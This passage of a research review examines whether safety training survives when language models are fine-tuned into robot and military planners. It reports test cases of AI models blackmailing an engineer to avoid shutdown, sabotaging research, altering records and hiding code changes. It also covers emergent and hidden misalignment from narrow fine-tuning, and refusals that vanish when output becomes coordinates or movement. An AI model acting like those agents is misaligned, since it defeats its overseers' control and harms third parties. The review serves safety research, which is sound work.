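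Two predictions follow from the argument, and they need separate tests. Let m(θ, s) be how often a model with weights θ misbehaves in situation s. To test generalisation, researchers keep θ fixed and measure m in situations unlike those in the training data. To test survival, they train the model further on other data, which changes θ to θ′, and then measure m(θ′, s). A battlefield robot combines new weights with new situations, so its safety training would have to pass both tests.

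### Teaching a model reasons

The most detailed evidence on generalisation comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4's unethical behaviour in a set of fictional tests. The model worked as an agent with a strong goal and came across an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It took the unethical option 22 percent of the time, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime). The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training.

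| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model doesn't take the bait | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

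The difference between 15 and 3 percent is the closest thing here to a direct comparison of refusals and reasons, because the model resists temptation in every example of both datasets. To get the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The resulting answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just declining to misbehave.

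The advice data is less like the tests. A person describes a dilemma, such as whether to get around oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model suggests what to do. The model takes no action itself, yet training on these conversations improved how it acted as an agent. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its general-access models should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions rose to 19 percent.

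The model's explanations changed too. In the blackmail test, it had the goal of serving American interests, which is similar to the goal a military planner would have. Models that chose blackmail often cited that goal as their justification. After the advice training, the model considered five options in one answer and accepted the shutdown, reasoning that the company's leadership had the authority to order it.

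Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of AIs in general. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, then on a smaller amount of ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers' explanation is that a model falls back on its pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover, and pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

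One of their results fits this explanation. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A robot company will normally give a model a new name and a new job, so the model could lose part of its trained character before the company changes any weights. However, a fictional test of a chat model is weak evidence about how a vehicle would behave.

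### How far the lessons reach

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like the ones in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the broader methods. A low score on the original tests was therefore a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out a team's research plans, so the claim rests more on accumulated experience than on one controlled experiment. However, the same company published it seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when the newer methods had already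 gone into Claude's regular training. Lindsey also lists recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

Other follow-up work by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. After the progress in reducing blackmail, researchers explored a wide range of simulated deployments and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

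Some alignment training carries over to new conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

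These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how varied the training data is and how well the desired behavior is explained in it. The format of the data also seems to matter. The safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, which had been enough for chat assistants but not for agents. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to some of the chat exercises, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the exercises never required the tools. A planner like Scout AI's, which sends commands to vehicles, is closer to those agents than to a chat assistant. Values that a model learned only in conversation might not carry over to its work as a planner, even without fine-tuning.

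Besides generalisation, *Teaching Claude Why* tests whether the benefit of value training survives later training, though under easy conditions. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and the benefit of the documents lasted. But the exercises rewarded harmlessness, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the values. An earlier test was somewhat more neutral. One version trained on the documents and then on general chat and agent data, mostly harmless tasks such as maths and coding, and it kept its advantage over a version trained only on the general data. Neither test resembles a robot company's fine-tuning, where nothing may reward restraint.

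### Insecure code and the teaching control

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model broadly harmful, is a much harsher test of whether safety training survives. It also measures values more than refusals, because many of the test questions contain nothing to refuse. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole.

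*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints an example in which the user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer includes a check that should accept only addresses belonging to mycompany.com. In its pattern, a full stop matches any character, so the check also accepts notmycompany.com, which an attacker could register. The answers in the dataset don't warn the user about such security holes.

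*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. But the paper also cites earlier work that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

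*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* replaced the insecure code with incorrect advice in several fields, and every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the code did. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and a company that checks its data is more likely to miss the subtle errors.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that is directly relevant to military data. They kept the insecure answers and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner or teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Because the answers were identical, the purpose in the request must have made the difference.

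Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that difference in the training signal. Giordani computed the gradient that each example would produce in one set of weights near the output of the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Examples from the same dataset usually gave similar gradients, while gradients from the insecure and teaching sets were often at right angles or partly opposed to each other. Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, any two distinct groups would tend to look opposed, so the result is better evidence that the signals differ than that they conflict.

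Giordani also compared the insecure-code model with the base and chat models it came from. Each was tested on how likely it was to answer a question about its wishes with a harmful reply that began "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The chat model gave this reply a low probability. The base model and the insecure-code model both gave it a much higher one, and their predictions were strikingly similar. On this reading, fine-tuning on bad code wears away the later training and lets pretrained behaviour return, more than it teaches the model to be malicious.

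If Giordani is right, erosion could do less harm after value training through documents, because the documents change the behaviour that a model falls back on. That is speculation, since none of these studies fine-tuned such a model on harmful data. There is also evidence against the broader hope that better values last longer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment. It suggests that their good behaviour may be concentrated along a single direction in the model's activations, so that disturbing this direction affects all of that behaviour at once.

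Adding harmless data to fine-tuning can make the damage harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models then looked well aligned in standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers under a system prompt about coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A robot company that mixed safety examples into its mission data might likewise get a planner that answers ordinary questions well but misbehaves when it receives an order in mission format.

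### A vision-language model trained on prejudice

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, bring these experiments closer to robots by using a vision-language model, Google's small Gemma3-4B. They built a dataset of faces paired with leading questions and racist answers. In one example, the user asks whether a teenager is already involved in street crime, and the answer describes a made-up gang history. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 such samples with LoRA, in a single pass. Then they tested it on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 general text prompts, all unrelated to the training topic.

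Another AI model judged the answers on a scale from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. The model scored 1.37 on the image questions before fine-tuning and 70.71 afterwards. On the text prompts, it scored 41.19 after fine-tuning. The gap mattered most in a version with a LoRA of rank 8 instead of 128, which scored 39.12 on images but only 1.19 on text, so testing it with text alone would have missed the misalignment.

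These numbers measure severity, so 70.71 does not mean that 71 percent of answers were harmful. They are also biased upward. For each question, Gulati and Raval took three answers and kept the worst score; when they averaged the three, the image result was 55.23. They also told the judge to choose the higher range whenever it was unsure. The judge may also have confused misalignment with incompetence, since it gave 95 to a description of a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture. These problems would not explain a rise from 1.37 to 55, but they make the exact size of the effect doubtful.

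The paper's most alarming figure is the reported score of 39.12 on images for a model trained on data that was only 10 percent harmful. The paper gives exactly the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data, which might be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison also uses the model before any fine-tuning as its baseline. A model fine-tuned only on harmless answers would be a better baseline, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour too.

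Repairs worked only in part. Another round of training, on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field, brought the score down from 70.71 to 40.79. Gulati and Raval also tried steering, which leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations while the model runs. They computed the average difference c between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models and subtracted a multiple of it,

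h̃ = h − αc

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and α sets the strength of the correction. The best setting reached 50.36. The same strength at a different layer left the score at 69.09, probably because the correction made the answers less coherent.

### What a model might learn from strike data

In all of these experiments on emergent misalignment, the researchers chose bad data on purpose. The people who compile a military dataset, by contrast, consider its contents legitimate. None of the studies trained a model on strikes or targeting, so any prediction about whether such data would act like the insecure code or like the teaching control rests on analogy.

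One reason to expect harm is that a safety-trained model has learned to decline requests for help with killing people, and a strike dataset would pair such requests with compliance. Robot data also tends to omit reasons. An example might consist of the order "Engage the truck at the second waypoint", some camera images and a flight path, with no sign of who approved the attack or why the truck was a lawful target. The insecure-code requests also lacked a legitimate explanation. Recordings of real operations would include mistakes too. If annotators failed to remove strikes on the wrong people, the model would learn from subtly bad examples, which did slightly more damage in the advice experiments.

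One reason to expect little harm is that, in the teaching control, a legitimate purpose in the request was enough to prevent broad misalignment. A military order can supply such a purpose by identifying the target, naming the authority behind the attack and citing the rules of engagement. A model that gives insecure code or bad advice also betrays the person who asked for help, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that this is why deception rose more than anything else in GPT-4o. A drone that hits the target its commander chose deceives nobody on its own side, so the model would be less likely to generalise to betraying its users.

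The faces dataset weakens that last point. Its users ask prejudiced questions and get the prejudiced answers they seem to want, so the model isn't betraying them, but training on the dataset still made it misaligned on unrelated subjects. Harm to a third party may therefore be enough to cause misalignment when the data includes no acceptable purpose for it. A stated purpose seems the more promising protection, which suggests that well-documented orders would do less damage than bare commands.

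A good result of this kind would still be incomplete. The teaching control showed that models didn't turn malicious in general, but not that they would reject a bad request that came with a respectable explanation. A model fine-tuned on properly authorised strikes could stay pleasant in conversation yet learn to carry out any order in the official format, including one to attack an ambulance.

Much of a robot's training data, like Scout AI's driving commentary, won't involve violence. The closest comparison is fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken a model's refusals even though nothing in the data encourages malicious behavior. The planner's training data is more likely than the driving model's to describe strikes in words.

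Researchers could test the question directly by copying the design of the teaching control. They would pair one set of strike plans with two sets of orders, one bare and one giving the target's identity, the approval and the rules of engagement. To compare reasons with refusals, they would take two versions of the same model, one trained only to decline listed requests and the other also trained on explanations, and fine-tune each version separately on the plans with each set of orders. The evaluation would need mission-format dilemmas as well as everyday questions, because a model with hidden misalignment can pass the everyday ones.

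## What changes when a model outputs movement instead of words

The models in the fine-tuning experiments all answered in text, so they could express any refusal that survived. A VLA, which outputs movements, may have no way to express one. When a chat model writes "I can't help with that", those words are enough to withhold help, because the user could only have received text. In a robot, words and movement may come from separate outputs, or the builder may have left out the text output. For each design, it therefore matters whether the model can still write a refusal and whether the motors would stop if it did.

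### Movement as tokens

The earliest VLAs encode movement in a form that a language model can already output. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. The model answers with eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the episode is over, the next three shift the robot's hand, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. For each number except the first, the builders divide the range of possible values into 256 equal bins, and the number identifies the bin.

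Suppose the hand can shift sideways by anything from −5 to +5 centimetres. Each bin is then 10/256, or about 0.039 centimetres wide, and a shift of 1.2 centimetres falls into bin 158, counting from zero. The model learns to output the token for 158 in the same way as it once learned to output the next word. For a single movement, training minimises

−Σ log p(bₖ | o, ℓ, b₁, …, bₖ₋₁)

where o is the image, ℓ the instruction and bₖ the correct bin for the k-th number.

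The bins need 256 tokens in the vocabulary. One of RT-2's two backbones already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, the researchers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose builders overwrote the last 256 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary. They trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations and counted the loss on the movement tokens only. They went through the data 27 times because the robot kept improving, while one or two passes are normal for a language model.

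RT-2 can still answer ordinary questions about pictures in words, so in that mode it could also refuse. On a robot task it can't, because the software allows only valid movement tokens. If A is the set of those tokens and p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, the robot samples from

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summing over every u in A

and every token outside A gets a probability of zero. Suppose the model puts 99 percent of its probability on the word "I", as the start of "I can't do that", and spreads the other 1 percent over movement tokens. The rule discards the 99 percent and scales the rest up to 100, so the arm moves. The token that ends the episode could in principle serve as a refusal, but in training it signals that the robot has finished the job.

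OpenVLA keeps most of Llama 2's vocabulary, so it has the tokens to write a refusal. But its robot training never rewards one, and words don't correspond to any of the bins that represent robot movements. If the model did produce a sentence, the surrounding code would determine whether the arm stopped, crashed or repeated its last command.

### Movement from a separate head

Bins limit precision, and generating a movement one token at a time is slow. Many newer VLAs therefore have an action head that outputs continuous numbers. The best-known example is π0. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) describes it as Google's PaliGemma VLM with a "flow-matching" head.

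A flow-matching head starts from random numbers and shifts them, in small steps, until they form a usable movement. To train it, the builder takes a movement a₁ from a demonstration and some random noise a₀, and mixes them in proportion τ, so that aτ = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁. The head has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, write the loss for a head of this kind as the average of

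‖v(aτ, τ, H) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

where v is the head's prediction and H is the internal state of the backbone. If the noise is −0.8 and the right movement is 1.2, the correct prediction is 2.0 everywhere along the way. At run time, ten steps of one tenth each add 0.2 at a time and carry −0.8 to 1.2.

This calculation involves no words. The backbone might keep its ability to write text, but the head reads H, not the text, so a robot could display a refusal on a screen and move anyway. The head can output zeros, which would keep some robots still, though not a drone in flight. This would work as a refusal only if the training data included examples that pair harmful instructions with staying still. H may still contain information about harm, which researchers have looked for with probes, but the loss does not train the head to use it.

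*When and What to Prune?* (2026) evaluates its method on both token-based and flow-based VLAs because they generate movement so differently. Anyone testing refusals would also need to test both types. A tester can search OpenVLA's output for words, but can judge π0 only by its movement.

### A backbone that training can't reach

A builder can keep robot training from damaging the backbone by freezing it, which means holding its weights fixed and training only the head. The backbone is then still the original model, so it will refuse harmful typed questions exactly as often as before.

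A related method, gradient insulation, lets the head read the backbone's state but stops the head's errors from changing the backbone. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, describe one version, the backbone still learns from movement tokens. The total loss is roughly

L = L_tokens(θ) + L_flow(ψ; sg[H])

where θ stands for the backbone's weights and ψ for the head's, and "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the point where corrections from the head end. Insulation is therefore weaker than freezing. The first term continues to change θ, and refusals could weaken through it.

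Yu and colleagues built a more elaborate design, TwinBrainVLA, which contains two copies of the same VLM, one frozen and one trained to control the robot. At every layer, the second copy has access to the frozen copy's activations. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the VLM, the design succeeded on 64.5 percent of trials in a simulator, compared with 55.2 percent for an ordinary VLA with one copy. When the researchers trained both copies, success fell to 58.8 percent. So builders have a performance reason to preserve the original model, independent of safety.

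TwinBrainVLA's frozen copy does not give the robot working refusals. That copy could write a refusal if someone asked it a question, but it isn't asked for text during control. It passes activations to the other copy, and only that copy feeds the action head. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its robot contains an unmodified safety-trained model, even though the robot might carry out every harmful order it received.

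Freezing part of a model can also make it worse at controlling a robot. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks in a sequence of five a simulated robot completed. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the backbone, the average fell from 3.86 to 2.86 when the researchers froze the image encoder, the part that processes images. With PaliGemma, it fell from 3.51 to 0.50. The researchers concluded that the visual features that help a model talk about a scene differ from those it needs to act in it. Most builders will therefore want to retrain at least the image encoder. Even if they left the language model unchanged, it would then receive inputs that its safety training never covered.

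### Movement written as language

The design with the most room for a refusal leaves the output as text. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, had Google's Gemini relabel robot demonstrations in English, and used them to fine-tune the chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT with LoRA. The result, VLM2VLA, works in three stages:

p(l, m, a | o, L) = p(l | o, L) · p(m | l, o) · p(a | m, l, o)

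Given an image and an instruction, the model first writes a subtask, such as moving to the carrot. It then writes a rough motion plan ("move down and slightly forward") and finally the movement itself, as numbers in ordinary text. Training uses the usual next-token loss.

VLM2VLA could write "I can't help with that" in place of a subtask, much as Gemma would in a chat. But the later stages take the subtask as input, and the model might well still write numbers after a refusal. A separate Gemini model, the verifier, looks at the scene after each cycle and decides whether to retry the subtask or go on to the next. Because it only checks whether the subtask is finished, it would probably treat a refusal as an unfinished subtask and have the robot try again, unless an engineer added a rule that stopped the robot.

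The design is also slow. One cycle took a median of 6.1 seconds, which would be far too long for flying a drone, although a mission planner could tolerate the delay. The robot could move its hand but not rotate it.

Writing movements as text doesn't by itself leave room for refusals either. *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write movements as plain whole numbers, with no new tokens and no action head. The resulting model did better on a standard simulated benchmark than several VLAs with far more robot training, including π0. Its system prompt ends with "Provide only space-separated numbers. Nothing else." Training also updated every weight, in 64 passes over data in which every answer was a string of numbers. The model can still write any text in principle, but its training leaves it little chance of writing a refusal.

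### The same request, answered with a location

A model can stop refusing a request when asked for a different kind of output, even before anyone trains it on robot data. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, using models that can answer a question about a picture either in words or by marking the answer with a point or a box. Marking the answer, called grounding, is a common way to tell a robot which object to move toward.

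The researchers prepared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair used the same picture and question but called for different forms of answer. For example, one question asked which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone. A model refused to answer this in words but drew a box around an object when the request called for a location.

The three sets of requests were VLSU, which combines harmless pictures with harmful intentions, BBQ-V, which asks questions about people that can only be answered with a stereotype, and Asimov-2.0, which covers physical danger around robots. When models had to answer with a location instead of words, the average refusal rate across five models fell from 62.9 to 19.4 percent on VLSU, from 75.9 to 16.7 percent on BBQ-V, and from 43.8 to 12.7 percent on Asimov-2.0. Every model refused less often on every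 set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up best, falling from 93.6 to 74.1 percent on VLSU, but it fell from 86.0 to 39.6 percent on Asimov-2.0.

These numbers may even overstate how often the models refused. The judge, another AI model, also counted an answer as a refusal if it was empty or marked only irrelevant objects, so a model that failed to find the target was counted as refusing.

VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning can have little effect on its final answer. On BBQ-V, the reasoning supported refusing 64.5 percent of the requests, but the final answer marked a target in more than 99 percent of them.

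Standing instructions to refuse didn't close the gap, even when they let the model return a dummy box instead of a real one. With that option, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of refusing to give locations rose from 9.7 to 39.5 percent on VLSU, but only from 4.9 to 11.0 percent on Asimov-2.0. The model also refused 43.7 percent of VLSU's harmless questions in words, up from none.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained only the language model, on 120 to 300 refusals, most of them in answer to requests for a location. They added harmless requests that the model should fulfil and 1,548 ordinary object-finding exercises. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B refused harmful requests before and after one version of this training, which taught it to refuse in plain text.

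| Test | Words, before | Location, before | Words, after | Location, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU | 78.0% | 9.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| BBQ-V | 88.8% | 15.0% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Asimov-2.0 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 79.9% | 68.9% |

The model found objects about as accurately as before (65.4 percent, compared with 65.5). It became more cautious, refusing 24.7 percent of harmless requests on a separate test, up from 15.3 percent. Asimov-2.0 is the most demanding of the three tests because the training included nothing from its field. On that test, the trained model refused 97.2 percent of requests for a location when the potential victim was a human, but only 64.0 percent when it was property and 59.0 percent when it was a robot.

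Another experiment, the most relevant to robots, varied the form of the safety examples. When all of them were questions and answers, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals in words rose to 86.5 percent on VLSU, but its refusals to give locations fell to 1.8 percent, lower than before any training. Using only location-form safety examples raised both rates. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first mixture had only 20 refusals and the second had 100, though 20 were enough to change the model's answers in words. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train these models, which learn to refuse in text but to give coordinates when asked for a location.

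Target-marking systems use this kind of output. If an operator tells a VLM to box every vehicle carrying wounded soldiers, the boxes themselves are the harmful output, because the tracking software needs nothing else. When it outputs boxes, a safety-trained VLM may behave much like a narrow target detector, which never refuses. This is an inference from a study that used ordinary photographs, with no weapons or military images, and the gap could be larger or smaller in military use.

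The form of the refusal also matters in such a system. In another version of the training, the model learned to refuse by returning a tiny box in the corner of the image, so that downstream software would still receive valid coordinates. This helps only if the software is programmed to treat that box as a refusal. Otherwise, a tracker would treat the corner of the image as a new target.

### How much robot training erases

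Robot training changes a model's weights as well as its output, and the change can be drastic. In a preliminary study for TwinBrainVLA, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on robot data and tested them on questions about pictures. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL-4B's score dropped from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Random yes-or-no answers would score around 50 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability to recognize objects. A model that can't write "yes" is also unlikely to write a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

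The researchers also tried co-training, with equal amounts of robot data and general questions about pictures. Scores still fell steeply, though the researchers only plot this result and don't state a number. They write that co-training "merely mitigates the symptoms".

Hancock and colleagues compared several finished VLAs on similar tests. MMStar covers general questions about pictures, TextVQA requires the model to read text in them, and AI2D is about diagrams.

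| Model | Robot training | MMStar | TextVQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | None (OpenVLA's backbone) | 38.8 | 42.5 | 54.6 |
| OpenVLA | Robot data only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MolmoAct | Co-training | 1.2 | 57.5 | 2.0 |
| π0.5 | Co-training | 21.7 | 10.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | None (VLM2VLA's backbone) | 46.3 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| VLM2VLA | LoRA, movement as language | 48.0 | 64.9 | 74.0 |

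OpenVLA lost everything on these three tests, while VLM2VLA lost very little. Co-training had uneven effects. MolmoAct could still read text in pictures but failed almost completely on diagrams, perhaps because its training mixture preserved some kinds of answers but not others. The table has no scores for the original backbones of MolmoAct and π0.5, so it can't show how much either model lost.

A control experiment in *Actions as Language* suggests that it was mostly LoRA, not the wording of the movements, that protected VLM2VLA. A second version, trained to write its digits as ten rarely used tokens, kept similar scores (45.2, 64.2 and 74.1). The wording did affect what the robot could do with its knowledge. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 percent of trials and the second version in 30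 percent.

None of these tests measured refusals, and good scores on them are weak evidence that refusals survived. In the chat experiments by Guo and colleagues, a Llama model trained with LoRA kept nearly all of its general knowledge but answered almost half of the harmful requests. VLM2VLA could have the same problem.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of protective methods, because they used one code base and one backbone, PaliGemma, throughout. They asked a robot arm to touch one of three cards printed with emojis. Emojis are common online but almost absent from robot data, so a robot that picks the right card must be using knowledge from before its robot training. A standard VLA in the style of π0 touched a card in all 30 trials but chose correctly in only 11, about what guessing would give. Replacing the action head with movement tokens as the training target didn't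 help, with 10 correct choices in 30 trials. Freezing the backbone gave 20 correct choices in the 28 trials where the arm reached a card, and co-training gave 26 in 30.

The standard robot had perfect motor skills but could no longer use the knowledge in its backbone model. Testing only whether the arm worked would not have revealed this loss.

The co-training data here was far more specific than that used by Yu and colleagues, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. In the simulated version of the task, the model benefited from practice at naming the printed cards on the table as the robot would see them, but not from practice at naming emojis as plain images. If refusals work the same way, mixing ordinary chat refusals into a robot's training data may achieve little, and the examples would have to look like the robot's actual orders and camera images.

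### VLAs that resist forgetting

A paper with the title *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) appears to say the opposite of all this. It had π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 learn ten simulated robot tasks one after another, and measured how far success on the earlier tasks dropped. If cₖ,ₖ is the success rate on task k just after the model learned it, and cₖ,ⱼ is the rate after it learned a later task j, then forgetting is the average of

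cₖ,ₖ − cₖ,ⱼ

taken first over all the later tasks j for each task k, and then over the tasks k. When the models kept practising on stored samples from earlier tasks, about 20 percent of the original data, π0's success on old tasks rose slightly, by 1.6 percentage points, and GR00T's fell by 2.7 points. Three small models without pretraining lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points.

The models resisted forgetting only because their training still included the old data. Without it, on one set of tasks, π0's success on earlier tasks dropped by 69.6 points and GR00T's by 75.2. So this study and the one by Yu and colleagues agree that a VLA loses what its training data no longer contains. But this study measured earlier robot tasks, while Yu and colleagues measured answering questions in words. A small amount of practice on the old robot tasks probably helped so much because robot tasks resemble each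 other and need the same kind of output. Answering questions in words is a different kind of task and needs a different kind of output.

Keeping refusals in the data throughout robot training would be the equivalent of practising on old tasks, but a builder who only wants a robot to grasp cups has no reason to do that.

A more hopeful result in the same paper is that π0 relearned a lost task in about 6 to 11 percent of the steps it had originally needed, so some of the skill must have survived in the weights after the robot could no longer do the task. Fine-tuned chat models likewise kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests after they stopped refusing. The π0 study measured only robot tasks, so it is unknown whether a VLA would regain lost refusals as quickly.

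### Backbones that may never have refused

All of this assumes that the original model refused harmful requests before it was fine-tuned. Several popular VLAs are built on models that may never have refused many. Their builders seldom discuss safety training, since it doesn't help a robot pick up objects, so the last column of this table relies partly on judgement.

| Backbone | VLAs built on it | Safety training before robot training |
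|---|---|---|
| PaLI-X and PaLM-E | RT-2 | Unclear; research models trained on web images and text |
| Llama 2, inside Prismatic | OpenVLA | Probably little or none |
| PaliGemma | π0 | Probably little or none |
| Kosmos-2 | Test models in *VLM4VLA* | Unclear |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | VLA-0, TwinBrainVLA | Probably yes; Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful VLSU questions in words |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | VLM2VLA | Probably yes; an instruction-tuned chat model |

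*OpenVLA* calls its language model "Llama 2", which probably means the base model but could mean the safety-trained chat version. Even if it was the chat version, Prismatic's developers then fine-tuned it on about a million samples, mostly pictures with questions and answers. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on similar data weakened the chat version's refusals, so the model may have lost some of them before it was trained on any robot demonstrations.

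π0's backbone, PaliGemma, is a pretrained model that Google designed for others to fine-tune, not a chat assistant. If π0 carries out a harmful instruction, that may show only that its backbone was never trained to refuse. The Qwen and Gemma models are better for studying whether fine-tuning erodes safety training, because they had that training beforehand.

To tell whether robot training erased a model's refusals or the model never had them, a tester has to give the same harmful requests to the backbone first. Suppose two robots each carry out 95 of 100 harmful instructions. If one robot's backbone refused 78 of them in words and the other's refused 3, only the first robot can have lost many refusals to robot training.

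Even that comparison can mislead, because it changes the output and the weights at the same time. On VLSU, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate fell from 78.0 percent to 9.7 percent when it switched away from answering in words, with no change to its weights. If a robot built on it refused 5 percent of requests, robot training might account for less than 5 points of the total drop, and the switch in output for about 68. A fair test would therefore also ask the original backbone for something other than words, such as a location or a plan of movement. Nobody outside Scout AI can run either test for its vehicles, because the company hasn't named the models it started from.

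## What adapted robots do with harmful instructions

A general-purpose model can stop refusing harmful requests when it controls a robot, even if its weights have not changed. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a can of compressed air on a burner. When a user asked for step-by-step instructions, the models refused 73 percent of the time. When the same models received camera images and sent movement commands to a pair of simulated robot arms, they refused 19 percent of the time. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

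Some models misidentified the objects on the table, but giving them a list of the objects left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 18 percent. The rates are approximate because there were only five tasks, each with one wording. Still, a model that reliably refuses harmful instructions in chat may rarely refuse them when controlling a robot, even before a builder starts training it. Turning the model into a VLA then changes its weights as well.

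### Safe and unsafe twins

A robot that fails to push a fork into a socket may have refused or simply missed. To tell the difference, *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated household in which every harmful task has harmless versions with the same setting and motion, differing only in the detail that makes the task dangerous. For example, the arm pushes an object into a power socket in the harmful version and into a harmless slot in the other. A robot that can fill the slot probably has the skill to reach the socket.

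The collection has 51 harmful scenarios in seven categories, and the main experiment used ten pairs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs: π0, OpenVLA-OFT (a variant of OpenVLA), NORA and VLA-Adapter. They trained on 1,000 demonstrations of the harmless tasks, with no harmful instructions and no examples of declining one. They then ran each pair up to 300 times, using the harmful twin in half of the runs.

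HazardArena records three events in a run. The robot *attempts* a task when its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object or place. It *commits* when the gripper or the object reaches a position where harm is imminent, such as the space just around a socket. It *succeeds* when the simulator registers the task as complete, which on a harmful twin means the harm has happened. The events count only in that order, so a gripper that passes the socket on its way elsewhere doesn't count as a commit. The table shows averages over the ten pairs.

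| Model | Harmless: success | Harmful: attempt | Harmful: commit | Harmful: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

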